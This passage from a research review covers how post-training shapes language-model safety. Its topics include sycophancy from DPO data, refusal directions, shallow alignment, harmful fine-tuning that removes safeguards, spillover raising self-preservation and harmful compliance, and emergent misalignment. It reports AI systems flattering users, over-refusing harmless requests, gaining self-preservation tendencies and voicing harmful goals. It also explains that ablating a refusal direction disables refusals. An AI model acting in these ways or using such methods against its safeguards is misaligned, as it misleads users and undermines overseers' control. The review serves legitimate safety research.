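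For comparison, the team used DPO to train Qwen3 8B to prefer answers that took no position, but this worked badly. The resulting model clearly approved or criticised plans to cause harm in only six of 1,000 answers, too few for its endorsement rate to mean much. It still comforted users and accepted their account of events. When a user admitted to cheating on a partner, it replied that the user's feelings were valid, while the model trained by the four-step method called the cheating a betrayal of trust.

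The method needs no human labels for training, but it takes a lot of computation. Each training set has 1,000 prompts, and the procedure repeats three times. With ten answers per prompt and four simulated people judging each answer, it requires 30,000 answers and up to 120,000 judgements. The resulting pairs can be reused, since those built for Qwen3 8B also reduced social sycophancy in the 32-billion-parameter version.

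### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Developers can also raise sycophancy by accident. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the published stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose training data is also public. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from asking whether the model was sure to demanding that it admit a mistake.

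The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. In nearly half of the 260,000 DPO pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model again on these pairs alone, and then with the labels reversed.

| OLMo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12% |
| After DPO on all pairs | 32% |
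| After DPO with the large model's answers chosen | 35% |
| After DPO with the tiny model's answers chosen | 0.6% |

The pairs contain almost nothing that looks like sycophancy. Only 4% involve more than one exchange. A user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and in most of those the user asks for an update and both answers provide it. A judge model labeled 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

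The proposed explanation is that DPO teaches a model mainly what separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If one teacher writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is

reward(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers would write answer y. Training therefore pushes the model towards anything the first teacher does more often than the second, which may include behaviour that no training prompt calls for. Qwen3 32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

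To test this, the team trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the resulting models' sycophancy. This is strong evidence that the choice of teachers matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their sycophancy. Larger models tended to be more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio also partly reflects the gap in ability. A better test would pair equally capable teachers that differ only in sycophancy.

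The model needed at least 75,000 randomly selected pairs to become as sycophantic as the released DPO version, far more than the 1,000 that Pandey used to reduce sycophancy. Each ordinary pair seems to add only a little to the effect, whereas purpose-built pairs all push one behaviour in the same direction. This also makes the effect hard to remove by filtering the data. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an internal measure flagged as most suspicious did not reduce sycophancy.

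### How much the preference data is to blame

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy in three open models across their training stages, using three kinds of test, for nine comparisons. In every comparison, sycophancy at the end of SFT was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

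Both studies include OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The table compares the models' results before and after DPO. The first row comes from Blank's study and the others come from Yang's.

| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Brief challenge to a multiple-choice answer | 12% → 32% | slight fall |
| Escalating rebuttals on mathematics and medicine | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreement with the user's opinions | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
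| Social sycophancy | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

On tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer, the two studies agree that DPO made OLMo 3 yield more and Tülu 3 yield less. The data recipes may explain the difference, because Tülu 3's pairs used answers from many models, with a judge choosing between them. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, DPO more than doubled Tülu 3's sycophancy. Averaging across several models would hide this dependence on the recipe.

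The two studies disagree mainly about the size of the increase. For OLMo 3, DPO added 20 points in one study and 3.3 in the other. The second test started from a much higher rate, which left less room for an increase, but that can't be the whole reason. The odds of yielding, a measure that allows for different starting points, rose about 3.5-fold in the first test and only 1.15-fold in the second.

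The tests also differ in how they challenge the model. In Yang's study, another model wrote rebuttals that escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations. Blank's challenges were one or two short sentences. Some appealed to an expert, a textbook or research, but none explained why the answer was wrong. A plausible reading is that DPO made OLMo 3 much more likely to give in to brief, unexplained challenges, while detailed rebuttals already persuaded the SFT version most of the time. Running both kinds of challenge on the same questions would show whether this is right.

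Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular datasets. They found an internal direction linked to agreeing with users' opinions, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data. They infer that most of the models' exposure to sycophancy comes from SFT.

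Two results weaken that inference. When Blank and colleagues ran SFT on the chosen answers from OLMo 3's preference data, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did under DPO, so the amount of exposure to those answers can't be the only cause. And by Yang's measure, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, including Tülu 3, which became less likely to yield after DPO. A dataset's score therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of training on it.

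Still, these objections don't affect the broader finding that most sycophancy is present before preference training, because that finding rests on direct tests of the models. Some of that sycophancy may come indirectly from preference training, since other companies' finished models generated much of the SFT data. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from the reinforcement learning that followed DPO.

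### Keeping the benefits of DPO without the sycophancy

The simplest precaution for developers who generate their own preference data is to choose teachers with similar sycophancy rates, or to draw answers from a large pool of models, as Tülu 3 did. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve the problem without changing the data. It repeated the OLMo 3 experiment and also found very little sycophantic data to filter out. A judge model labelled less than 1% of the data sycophantic, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than chosen.

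Their method adds a penalty to the DPO loss. Before training, they find a direction in the SFT model's activations that separates sycophantic replies from others. During DPO, they estimate how strongly the model's preference for the chosen answer depends on that direction, square the estimate, and add a multiple of the square to the loss. The model can still learn to prefer the chosen answers, but its loss is higher if it relies on the sycophancy direction to do so.

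With a suitable penalty, OLMo 3 7B was about as sycophantic after DPO as it had been after SFT, and it kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six tests of general ability. Filtering the data or training more gently also reduced sycophancy, but both lost some of those gains. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

Training against an internal signal risks making that signal useless for monitoring, because the model may learn to represent sycophancy differently. Here, the original detector's score fell only slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931 (1 is perfect), and a detector retrained on the new model still separated sycophantic replies from others perfectly.

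## Why a small update can be enough, and where in the model it acts

Before Pandey trained Mistral 7B against sycophancy, the model's activations already carried a signal that the user was wrong. Qwen3-4B could already spot most unanswerable questions before the payphone run. In both cases, training mainly changed what the model did with information it already had. The main explanation for why a small safety update can be enough extends this to other behaviours. Pretraining text includes crime reports, safety warnings, polite refusals and admissions of ignorance, and a model that predicts such text well has to learn what sets it apart. A later update then only needs to connect an existing distinction to a different kind of answer, rather than teach the model what harm is.

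### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a general version of this explanation, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use when answering users, so a small set of examples should be enough for this. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

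Only 13 of the *LIMA* examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model still gave safe answers to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, but it did worse when the intent was only implied. Thirteen refusals are probably not enough in general. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same data, and the model's rate of harmful answers to plainly harmful requests rose from 66% to 84%. Nearly all the other examples showed the model doing what the user asked, which may have outweighed the refusals.

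Performance that keeps improving long after the model has learned the right format would be evidence against the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found this for mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. With 100 examples, Llama 3 had stopped making most of its formatting errors, but its reasoning errors kept falling as the examples increased into the thousands. Accuracy was roughly proportional to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples.

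They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B. The one trained on the *LIMA* examples solved 14.7% of school mathematics problems, while the one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, used as the judge, preferred the first model's answers 84% of the time. A judge that responds to style can therefore make training look complete when it isn't.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the original wording was too vague to test. They replace it with a measure of how much information a model still needs:

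C(T, δ | θ) = min length(P), over all programs P that score at least δ on task T when given the weights θ

A program here can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a trained LoRA adapter, so all three can be compared by their size in bits. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, OLMo 3 32B solved 72.2% of the school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%.

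The measure also quantifies the difference between installing a behaviour and strengthening one. The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the finished assistant gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Part of this 500-fold gap may arise because the assistant's post-training included the training problems from the same collection. The lengths are only upper limits, since a shorter program might exist, and none of the tasks tested a safety property.

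This version is consistent with the mathematics results, because very high scores could still need much more information. But it is hard to refute, because it says only that many useful tasks have short programs, with no fixed limit on "short". A narrower prediction, more useful to a developer, is that a safety property should need little training if the model's activations already separate the relevant cases, and a lot if they don't. If the activations separated the cases but training on thousands of good examples still failed to instill the property, that would count against the explanation.

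### What the output layer can change on its own

Chen and colleagues came close to testing this prediction for refusal. In its last step, a language model multiplies its activations by an output matrix to score every possible next token. The researchers froze all the earlier layers of the base versions of Llama 2 and trained only a change to this matrix, so that each model imitated its chat version. The training could change only which token the model chose next, not how it processed a given text.

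| Llama 2 model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Truthful and informative answers | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 66% | 34% | 3.7% |
| 7B with new output matrix | 0% | 66% | 14.0% |
| 7B chat | 0% | 68% | 23.0% |
| 13B base | 80% | 23% | 6.6% |
| 13B with new output matrix | 0% | 55% | 22.6% |
| 13B chat | 0% | 71% | 32.4% |

The new matrix reproduced the whole gain in safety, but on average only 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. In one example, the altered model worked through a shopping problem in the same orderly steps as the chat model, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

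The same matrix led the model to refuse harmful requests and to answer mathematics questions, so the base model's activations must already have differed between the two. But these are easy to distinguish, and the tests did not include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they don't show whether the base model could also distinguish blowing up a balloon from blowing up a house. The evidence for abstention is weaker still, because Li and Gu's probe read the activations of a finished assistant, which may have learned to recognise unanswerable questions during post-training.

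### The opening words of the answer

Chen and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) based their explanation of why safety training is fragile on this pattern. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has the same formula as the loss D in the payphone training. Here it compares a chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's, and it is zero wherever the two agree.

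Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from another model. They then ran an assistant and its base model over the same text and computed the divergence between their predictions at every position in the answer. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the assistant's predictions were close to the base model's.

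A second experiment helps explain why a change to the opening is enough. When the researchers made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had already learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply, so safety training only had to make such an opening likely.

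Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to change more than the first few tokens of its answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making the first token of a harmful answer 1,000 times less likely makes the whole answer 1,000 times less likely. In DPO, that change alone would add ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the log-probability margin between the preferred and harmful answers. People who write training examples rarely start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would earn it a low score.

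To make the change deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples of this unnatural kind. Half the time, the refusal directly followed the harmful request, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also added harmless instructions, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

The divergence from the base model then rose at later positions too. When an answer already contained 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the original model produced harmful content 42% to 57% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% for the new model. The success rate of automatically optimised attack prompts fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, a measure of general usefulness, slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

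Ordinary safety data lacks examples of recovery, and adding a few hundred was enough to make a change that was deeper in this sense. However, fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safeguard. The divergence shows only where in an answer the models behave differently, and many changes to the weights could produce the same pattern.

### One direction in the activations

At each layer, a model represents a token and its context as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B). A direction is a pattern across that list that can be strong or weak. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing that direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

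If refusal depends on a single pattern, a small update could teach a model to refuse by making harmful requests activate that pattern more strongly. The model would then over-refuse whenever a harmless prompt resembled a harmful one closely enough to activate the pattern too.

Later findings are more complicated. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. The second result fits the main explanation well because it separates recognising harm from acting on it.

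*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to refusals based on missing information or lack of ability. Steering a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. To explain this, the paper proposes that all kinds of refusal share a core set of internal features, while features specific to each kind shape its style. A single direction therefore doesn't fully describe how the model represents refusal, but it captures much of what controls whether the model refuses.

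### The pull of the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an account that depends on the amount of training data instead of a location in the model. They argue that further fine-tuning tends to return a model towards the text on which it trained most. The argument has five steps:

1. Prediction is equivalent to compression. Storing a token with probability p takes −log2 p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3. Training that improves a model's predictions also shortens the compressed text.
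2. A model trained on several datasets therefore acts as a single compressor for all of them. The number of bits it needs for each dataset shows how well it fits that dataset.
3. A model of limited size can't fit everything. The derivation represents each dataset as a branching tree of possible texts and assumes that the model captures only the top levels.
4. When datasets combine, the probability of each branch is an average weighted by their sizes, so the largest dataset dominates.
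5. Adding a small third dataset, which stands for later fine-tuning, worsens the fit to the first two. The fit to the smaller one worsens faster, by a factor in proportion to k, the ratio of their sizes.

If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and safety training 10 million, k would be a million. Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, in which the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

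The proof assumes that every token is a 0 or a 1, that larger models capture deeper levels of the tree, that the datasets don't overlap, and that the texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few texts making up most of the data. Ji and colleagues name the last assumption as the main theoretical limitation. A more serious gap is that the proof treats the three datasets as if the model compressed them together, so their order makes no difference. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and no longer includes the pretraining text. Taken literally, the same weighting would also give safety data little influence, yet a few hundred examples visibly change a model.

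The experiments provide some independent support. In one, the team saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's answers in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier version's answers might also be easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any pull towards pretraining.

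In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost their safety faster, and the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. But unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so this test can't show whether the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour or just learning from the new examples. A simple return to pretrained behaviour would also bring all the models to about the same level of safety, but those with more safe training ended up less safe than the others.

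### Looking for a separate place for safety

If safety training changed a distinct part of a model, a developer could protect that part during later fine-tuning. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version, then took the directions of largest change, and all combinations of those directions, as the candidate safety subspace.

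They then fine-tuned the safer models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples and kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace. Both kinds of training were more effective with this restriction than when updates were restricted to random directions. Any update within the candidate subspace seems to have a large effect.

Removing these directions did not filter out harm either. Training Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture with 20% harmful data raised its math accuracy from 47% to 60% and its harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale of 1 to 5. As the researchers removed more of the candidate subspace from the update, both increases shrank. The results were similar for a model whose safety training used only DPO.

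Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations for mathematics prompts with those for two collections of harmful prompts. The two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics. This does not necessarily contradict the finding of a refusal direction, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts each produce activations spanning 100 directions and share 99 of them. The overlap score would be 0.99 out of 1, yet a direction they don't share could still control refusal. The overlap results are therefore strong evidence against a separate safety region that a developer could isolate, but much weaker evidence against a single direction that controls refusal within a region the model uses for everything.

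### Moving the decision out of the opening words

The position account has a similar weakness, because the opening words matter most only when a model starts to answer immediately. To resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the model if its written decision matched the known type of conversation and a reply followed.

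The team compared the trained model with an untrained one that followed the same format. The KL divergence was spread over the whole assessment rather than concentrated in the first few tokens, and it peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The researchers note that this follows from the design, since the format postpones the decision. The result therefore refutes the idea that safety training must act on the first few words, but supports the broader idea that a short stretch of text can determine the rest of the answer.

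Other tests support that broader idea more directly. Replacing the written decision could make the reply safer or less safe, and forcing a decision to refuse produced a safe reply every time, even before training. Removing the decision from the format did more damage than removing the assessment, which mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests.

| Model | Safe replies before | With the format only | After training | Over-refusal before | After training |
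|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |

The safety figures are averages over five sets of conversations, and over-refusal is measured with XSTest. Over-refusal rose sharply, which suggests that training made the models much more willing to refuse without improving their judgement as much. The trained Llama still gave unsafe replies to about 41% of attacks written by people.

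### Safety labels throughout pretraining

If safety training is fragile because it comes late and uses little data, starting it during pretraining should help. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this by pretraining a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They divided the text into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier label each one. After each segment, they inserted a short "reflection", which marked it as safe or named the kind of harm. An unsafe label also ended the text, so the model learned to stop there. Fine-tuning used the same format.

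The team also trained a model with the reflections added only in post-training. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe responses, compared with 91.2% for the model with reflections throughout. Precision, the share of unsafe verdicts that were correct, fell slightly, from 97.8% to 94.9%. The most important comparison for elasticity came from fine-tuning on harmful data. The reflections learned only in post-training disappeared quickly, while those from pretraining lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

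However, the protection depended on who controlled the model. In the main tests, the provider added about 30 of its own examples to a customer's fine-tuning data and made the model start each answer with a reflection. The table shows attack success with and without these two measures.

| Fine-tuning data | With the provider's measures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mathematics | 0% | 20.75% |
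| Harmful examples | 7% | 79.5% |

A behaviour that the model had practised throughout pretraining still failed under a small amount of harmful fine-tuning. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this. The model may still have been able to recognise harm but no longer started the reflection that would have stopped it. Since the experiment removed both measures together, it can't show which mattered more.

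The method also takes a lot of computation. Running a 600-million-parameter classifier over 100 billion tokens takes at least 1.2 × 10^20 operations, by the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token. That is about 900 times the computation in the earlier estimate for DPO on 1,000 pairs. A developer who starts from a finished model can't use the method.

### Which properties should be expensive

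If small updates mostly connect existing knowledge to behaviour, how much training they take should depend on whether the model already has that knowledge. The Llama 2 results fit this pattern. So do the hallucination results, where one question was enough for abstention but training a model to prefer true statements took around ten thousand pairs.

Some parts of a behaviour can take much less training than others. Refusal becomes harder when the harmful intent is only implied, as it was in the prompts where the *LIMA* model did worst, or when a user spreads it over a long conversation. Similarly, a model can learn to hold its position against a user with little training, but learning to yield only to sound evidence should take more, because the model has to judge the evidence. When a model lacks that judgement, training mostly shifts its threshold, as it did with Trust-Align.

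Removing an ability should also be harder than discouraging its use. Li and colleagues studied this by teaching small models which invented compounds cause which health effects. The models were allowed to list a compound's side effects, but not to name a compound that would cause a given harm. The team removed every training example that answered the forbidden kind of question. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43% of such questions, because it could work backwards from the side effects. Removing all mention of harmful effects reduced the rate almost to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

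## How far a narrow change spreads to other behaviour

If a small update mostly links a model's existing knowledge to a different kind of answer, it may also change answers that the developer did not think to train or test. The change can spread to new prompts of the same kind, for example from some requests about hacking to others. It can spread further, to other categories of the same property, as when training on hacking makes a model refuse to help with violence. The furthest it can spread is to other properties, such as flattery or honesty. A change in a property that the training did not target is usually called spillover.

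Most tests of narrow training, including Pandey's test for sycophancy, cover only the behaviour closest to what was trained. Effects on less similar behaviour matter because a developer may have examples of only a few kinds of harm and want the model to refuse other kinds too, without becoming less honest or less caring.

### From one category of harm to others

To measure spread between categories, Guan and colleagues sorted safety pairs into cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity, which included insults, manipulation and discrimination. They ran DPO separately on each group and on a general mixture, then tested every model on all four kinds of prompt, worded to suppress refusal. The training groups had almost no prompts in common. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three runs.

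| Training pairs | General prompts | Cybercrime | Physical harm | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 61.2% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| General mixture (1,500) | 7.1% | 24.9% | 14.7% | 3.6% |
| Cybercrime (787) | 17.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 4.0% |
| Physical harm (1,500) | 8.0% | 24.9% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Toxicity (1,500) | 9.3% | 35.8% | 16.0% | 3.1% |

Refusal spread widely beyond the category of harm used in training. Training on cybercrime alone more than halved the attack success rate on general prompts, and training on physical harm worked almost as well as training on the general mixture for every kind of prompt.

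The topic of the training pairs mattered little. Pairs about physical harm reduced attack success on cybercrime prompts to 24.9%, while the cybercrime pairs reduced it only to 42.3%. This is probably partly because there were half as many cybercrime pairs, so training on them took about 12 updates instead of 23 at the main experiment's batch size. The cybercrime pairs also matched their own test only loosely, because each pair had to be labelled as both cybercrime and privacy violation, while the test prompts were about breaking into computer systems.

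The same cybercrime training did not lower Qwen2.5 14B's attack success on cybercrime prompts (37.3% before, 38.3% after) or on general prompts (38.7% before, 41.3% after). Because the model hadn't learned the trained category, the result on general prompts isn't evidence that a learned change failed to spread. Training on 1,500 pairs about physical harm lowered attack success from 36.0% to 25.3% on physical harm prompts and from 38.7% to 30.3% on general prompts, slightly below the 32.3% reached with the general mixture. The cybercrime training seems to have failed on this model because there was too little of it, not because its topic was too narrow.

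These figures cover only harmful prompts, but a general rise in refusals is unlikely to explain Llama's gains, because its over-refusal did not rise in the main experiment.

### Five hundred examples from one category

A stricter test removes the target category from the training data. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that followed instructions but had no safety training. This model gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 harmful requests.

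The team wrote safety examples in three steps:

1. The untrained model answered a harmful prompt, usually by complying.
2. A much larger model criticised and rewrote the answer over several rounds, following a written list of principles called a constitution.
3. The original prompt and the final rewrite became one training example.

Each dataset had 500 safety examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones, with a tenth of the total held back. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the "broad" datasets, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the "narrow" ones. Two judge models screened the harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the prompts about illegal acts for misinformation. They flagged 2 of 700 harassment prompts and none of the prompts about illegal acts.

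Del Pinal's team repeated this with four constitutions, based on consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (judging them by duties and rules), virtue ethics and subordination to humans. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over the four constitutions.

| Test prompts | Before training | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
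| Illegal acts | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| All 240 | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |

The authors call this "emergent alignment". Training only on harassment examples cut harmful answers about chemical and biological topics from 98% to 39%, and training only on examples of illegal acts cut harmful answers about misinformation from 91% to 20%. The chemical and biological test has only 42 prompts, so each model's rate could be off by about 15 points, but the improvement is several times larger than that.

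However, the spread was far from complete. The harassment models were nearly as safe as the broad ones on harassment, but gave about four times as many harmful answers on chemical and biological topics. The models trained on illegal acts did as well as the broad ones on those topics, with 9% harmful answers. This is a weaker test of spread, because the team screened that dataset only for misinformation, and many chemical requests are also requests for help with a crime, such as the test prompt that asks where to buy party drugs.

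This is a favourable case for spread because the model almost never refused before training, so any general tendency to refuse would improve its results a lot. The tests included no harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they can't show how much of the gain came from over-refusal. The requests also didn't use wording designed to get past refusal. The experiment covers one small model and two training categories, and the team says future work should try many more combinations.

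### The reasons carry over too

Del Pinal and colleagues also found that the change spread to a different property. They asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics, none of which resembled the training prompts. The harassment datasets for the four constitutions used the same prompts and all trained the model to refuse, but the refusals gave different reasons.

Training on a few hundred harassment refusals changed the ethical views the model expressed. Before training, it agreed with 63% of the deontological statements and 61% of the utilitarian ones, which favour maximising overall happiness. After training on refusals written from a deontological constitution, it agreed with 96% and 35% respectively. After training on refusals written from a consequentialist constitution, it agreed with 32% and 84%.

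It is less clear whether the training changed how the models make decisions. The refusals often mentioned principles, and some of the trained models' questionnaire answers repeat the constitution's language, so part of the effect may be a change in vocabulary. The pattern was also uneven. The model trained on the subordinate constitution with broad data agreed less often than before training that it should defer to authority, mainly because it took no clear position on about two thirds of all the statements.

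Including reasons in refusal examples helped to limit over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiment, but in these results the reasons also affected answers on another subject, which a developer may or may not want.

### Spillover between 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover more systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They built tests for 24 traits, including sycophancy, cooperation, power-seeking and willingness to help harm someone, then increased one trait at a time and measured all the others. They tried four ways of increasing a trait: an instruction in the system prompt (text that the developer places before the conversation), eight worked examples in the prompt, SFT on 50 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

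A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The team then converted the scores so that changes near the ends of the scale would count for more:

z = average of ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)) / σ

Here s is the judge's score for one answer, the average is over the test prompts for that trait, and σ is the standard deviation of the converted scores. A rise from 50 to 90 counts about as much as a rise from 90 to 99. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in z for B after the developer increases A.

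Across 237 successful runs, the median ratio of the average change in the other traits, ignoring direction, to the change in the target trait was 0.27. This ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model. Runs that changed the target more also changed the other traits more. If training raises a trait by 2 units, the others will typically move by about half a unit on average, some up and some down.

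The ratio is slightly higher than the true spillover because it ignores the direction of each change, so random variation counts as spillover. The team ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap in meaning, so it is not surprising that both change.

Several harmless-looking traits had unwelcome effects. The figures below are averages over the three models after SFT, and each effect went in the same direction in all three.

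| Trait the training increased | Other trait that rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Helping with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Helping with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Deontological ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Training on cooperation made the model more willing to help someone take revenge. It also lowered the model's scores for agreeableness and for caring about the user, by 0.52 each, so being too eager to please does not seem to explain the result.

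Part of this effect probably has little to do with cooperation. In Qwen3.5-9B, SFT runs for other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Even three neutral datasets, written to show no particular trait, raised compliance by 0.15 and lowered care by 0.34. Hunter and colleagues call this shared movement "drift".

Qwen3.5-9B's traits drifted back towards those of its base model. The traits that shifted most were largely those on which the assistant and the base model had differed, with a correlation of 0.88. A brief run of SFT seems to undo some of the character that post-training gave the model, whatever the new examples teach. These runs were very short, with one pass over 50 demonstrations taking about seven updates at a batch size of 8.

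A model can also pick up traits from the model that wrote its demonstrations. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from three other models, with no target trait. Llama's traits moved strongly towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), but the match was no better than chance for Nemotron. Similarly, OLMo 3 became more sycophantic when a more sycophantic model wrote its chosen answers.

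### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known example of unwanted spread, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write programs with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

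Later work produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other training data, but it is less universal than the first reports suggested. Betley's best-known figure, a 20% misalignment rate, came from eight questions that the team chose after seeing that the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

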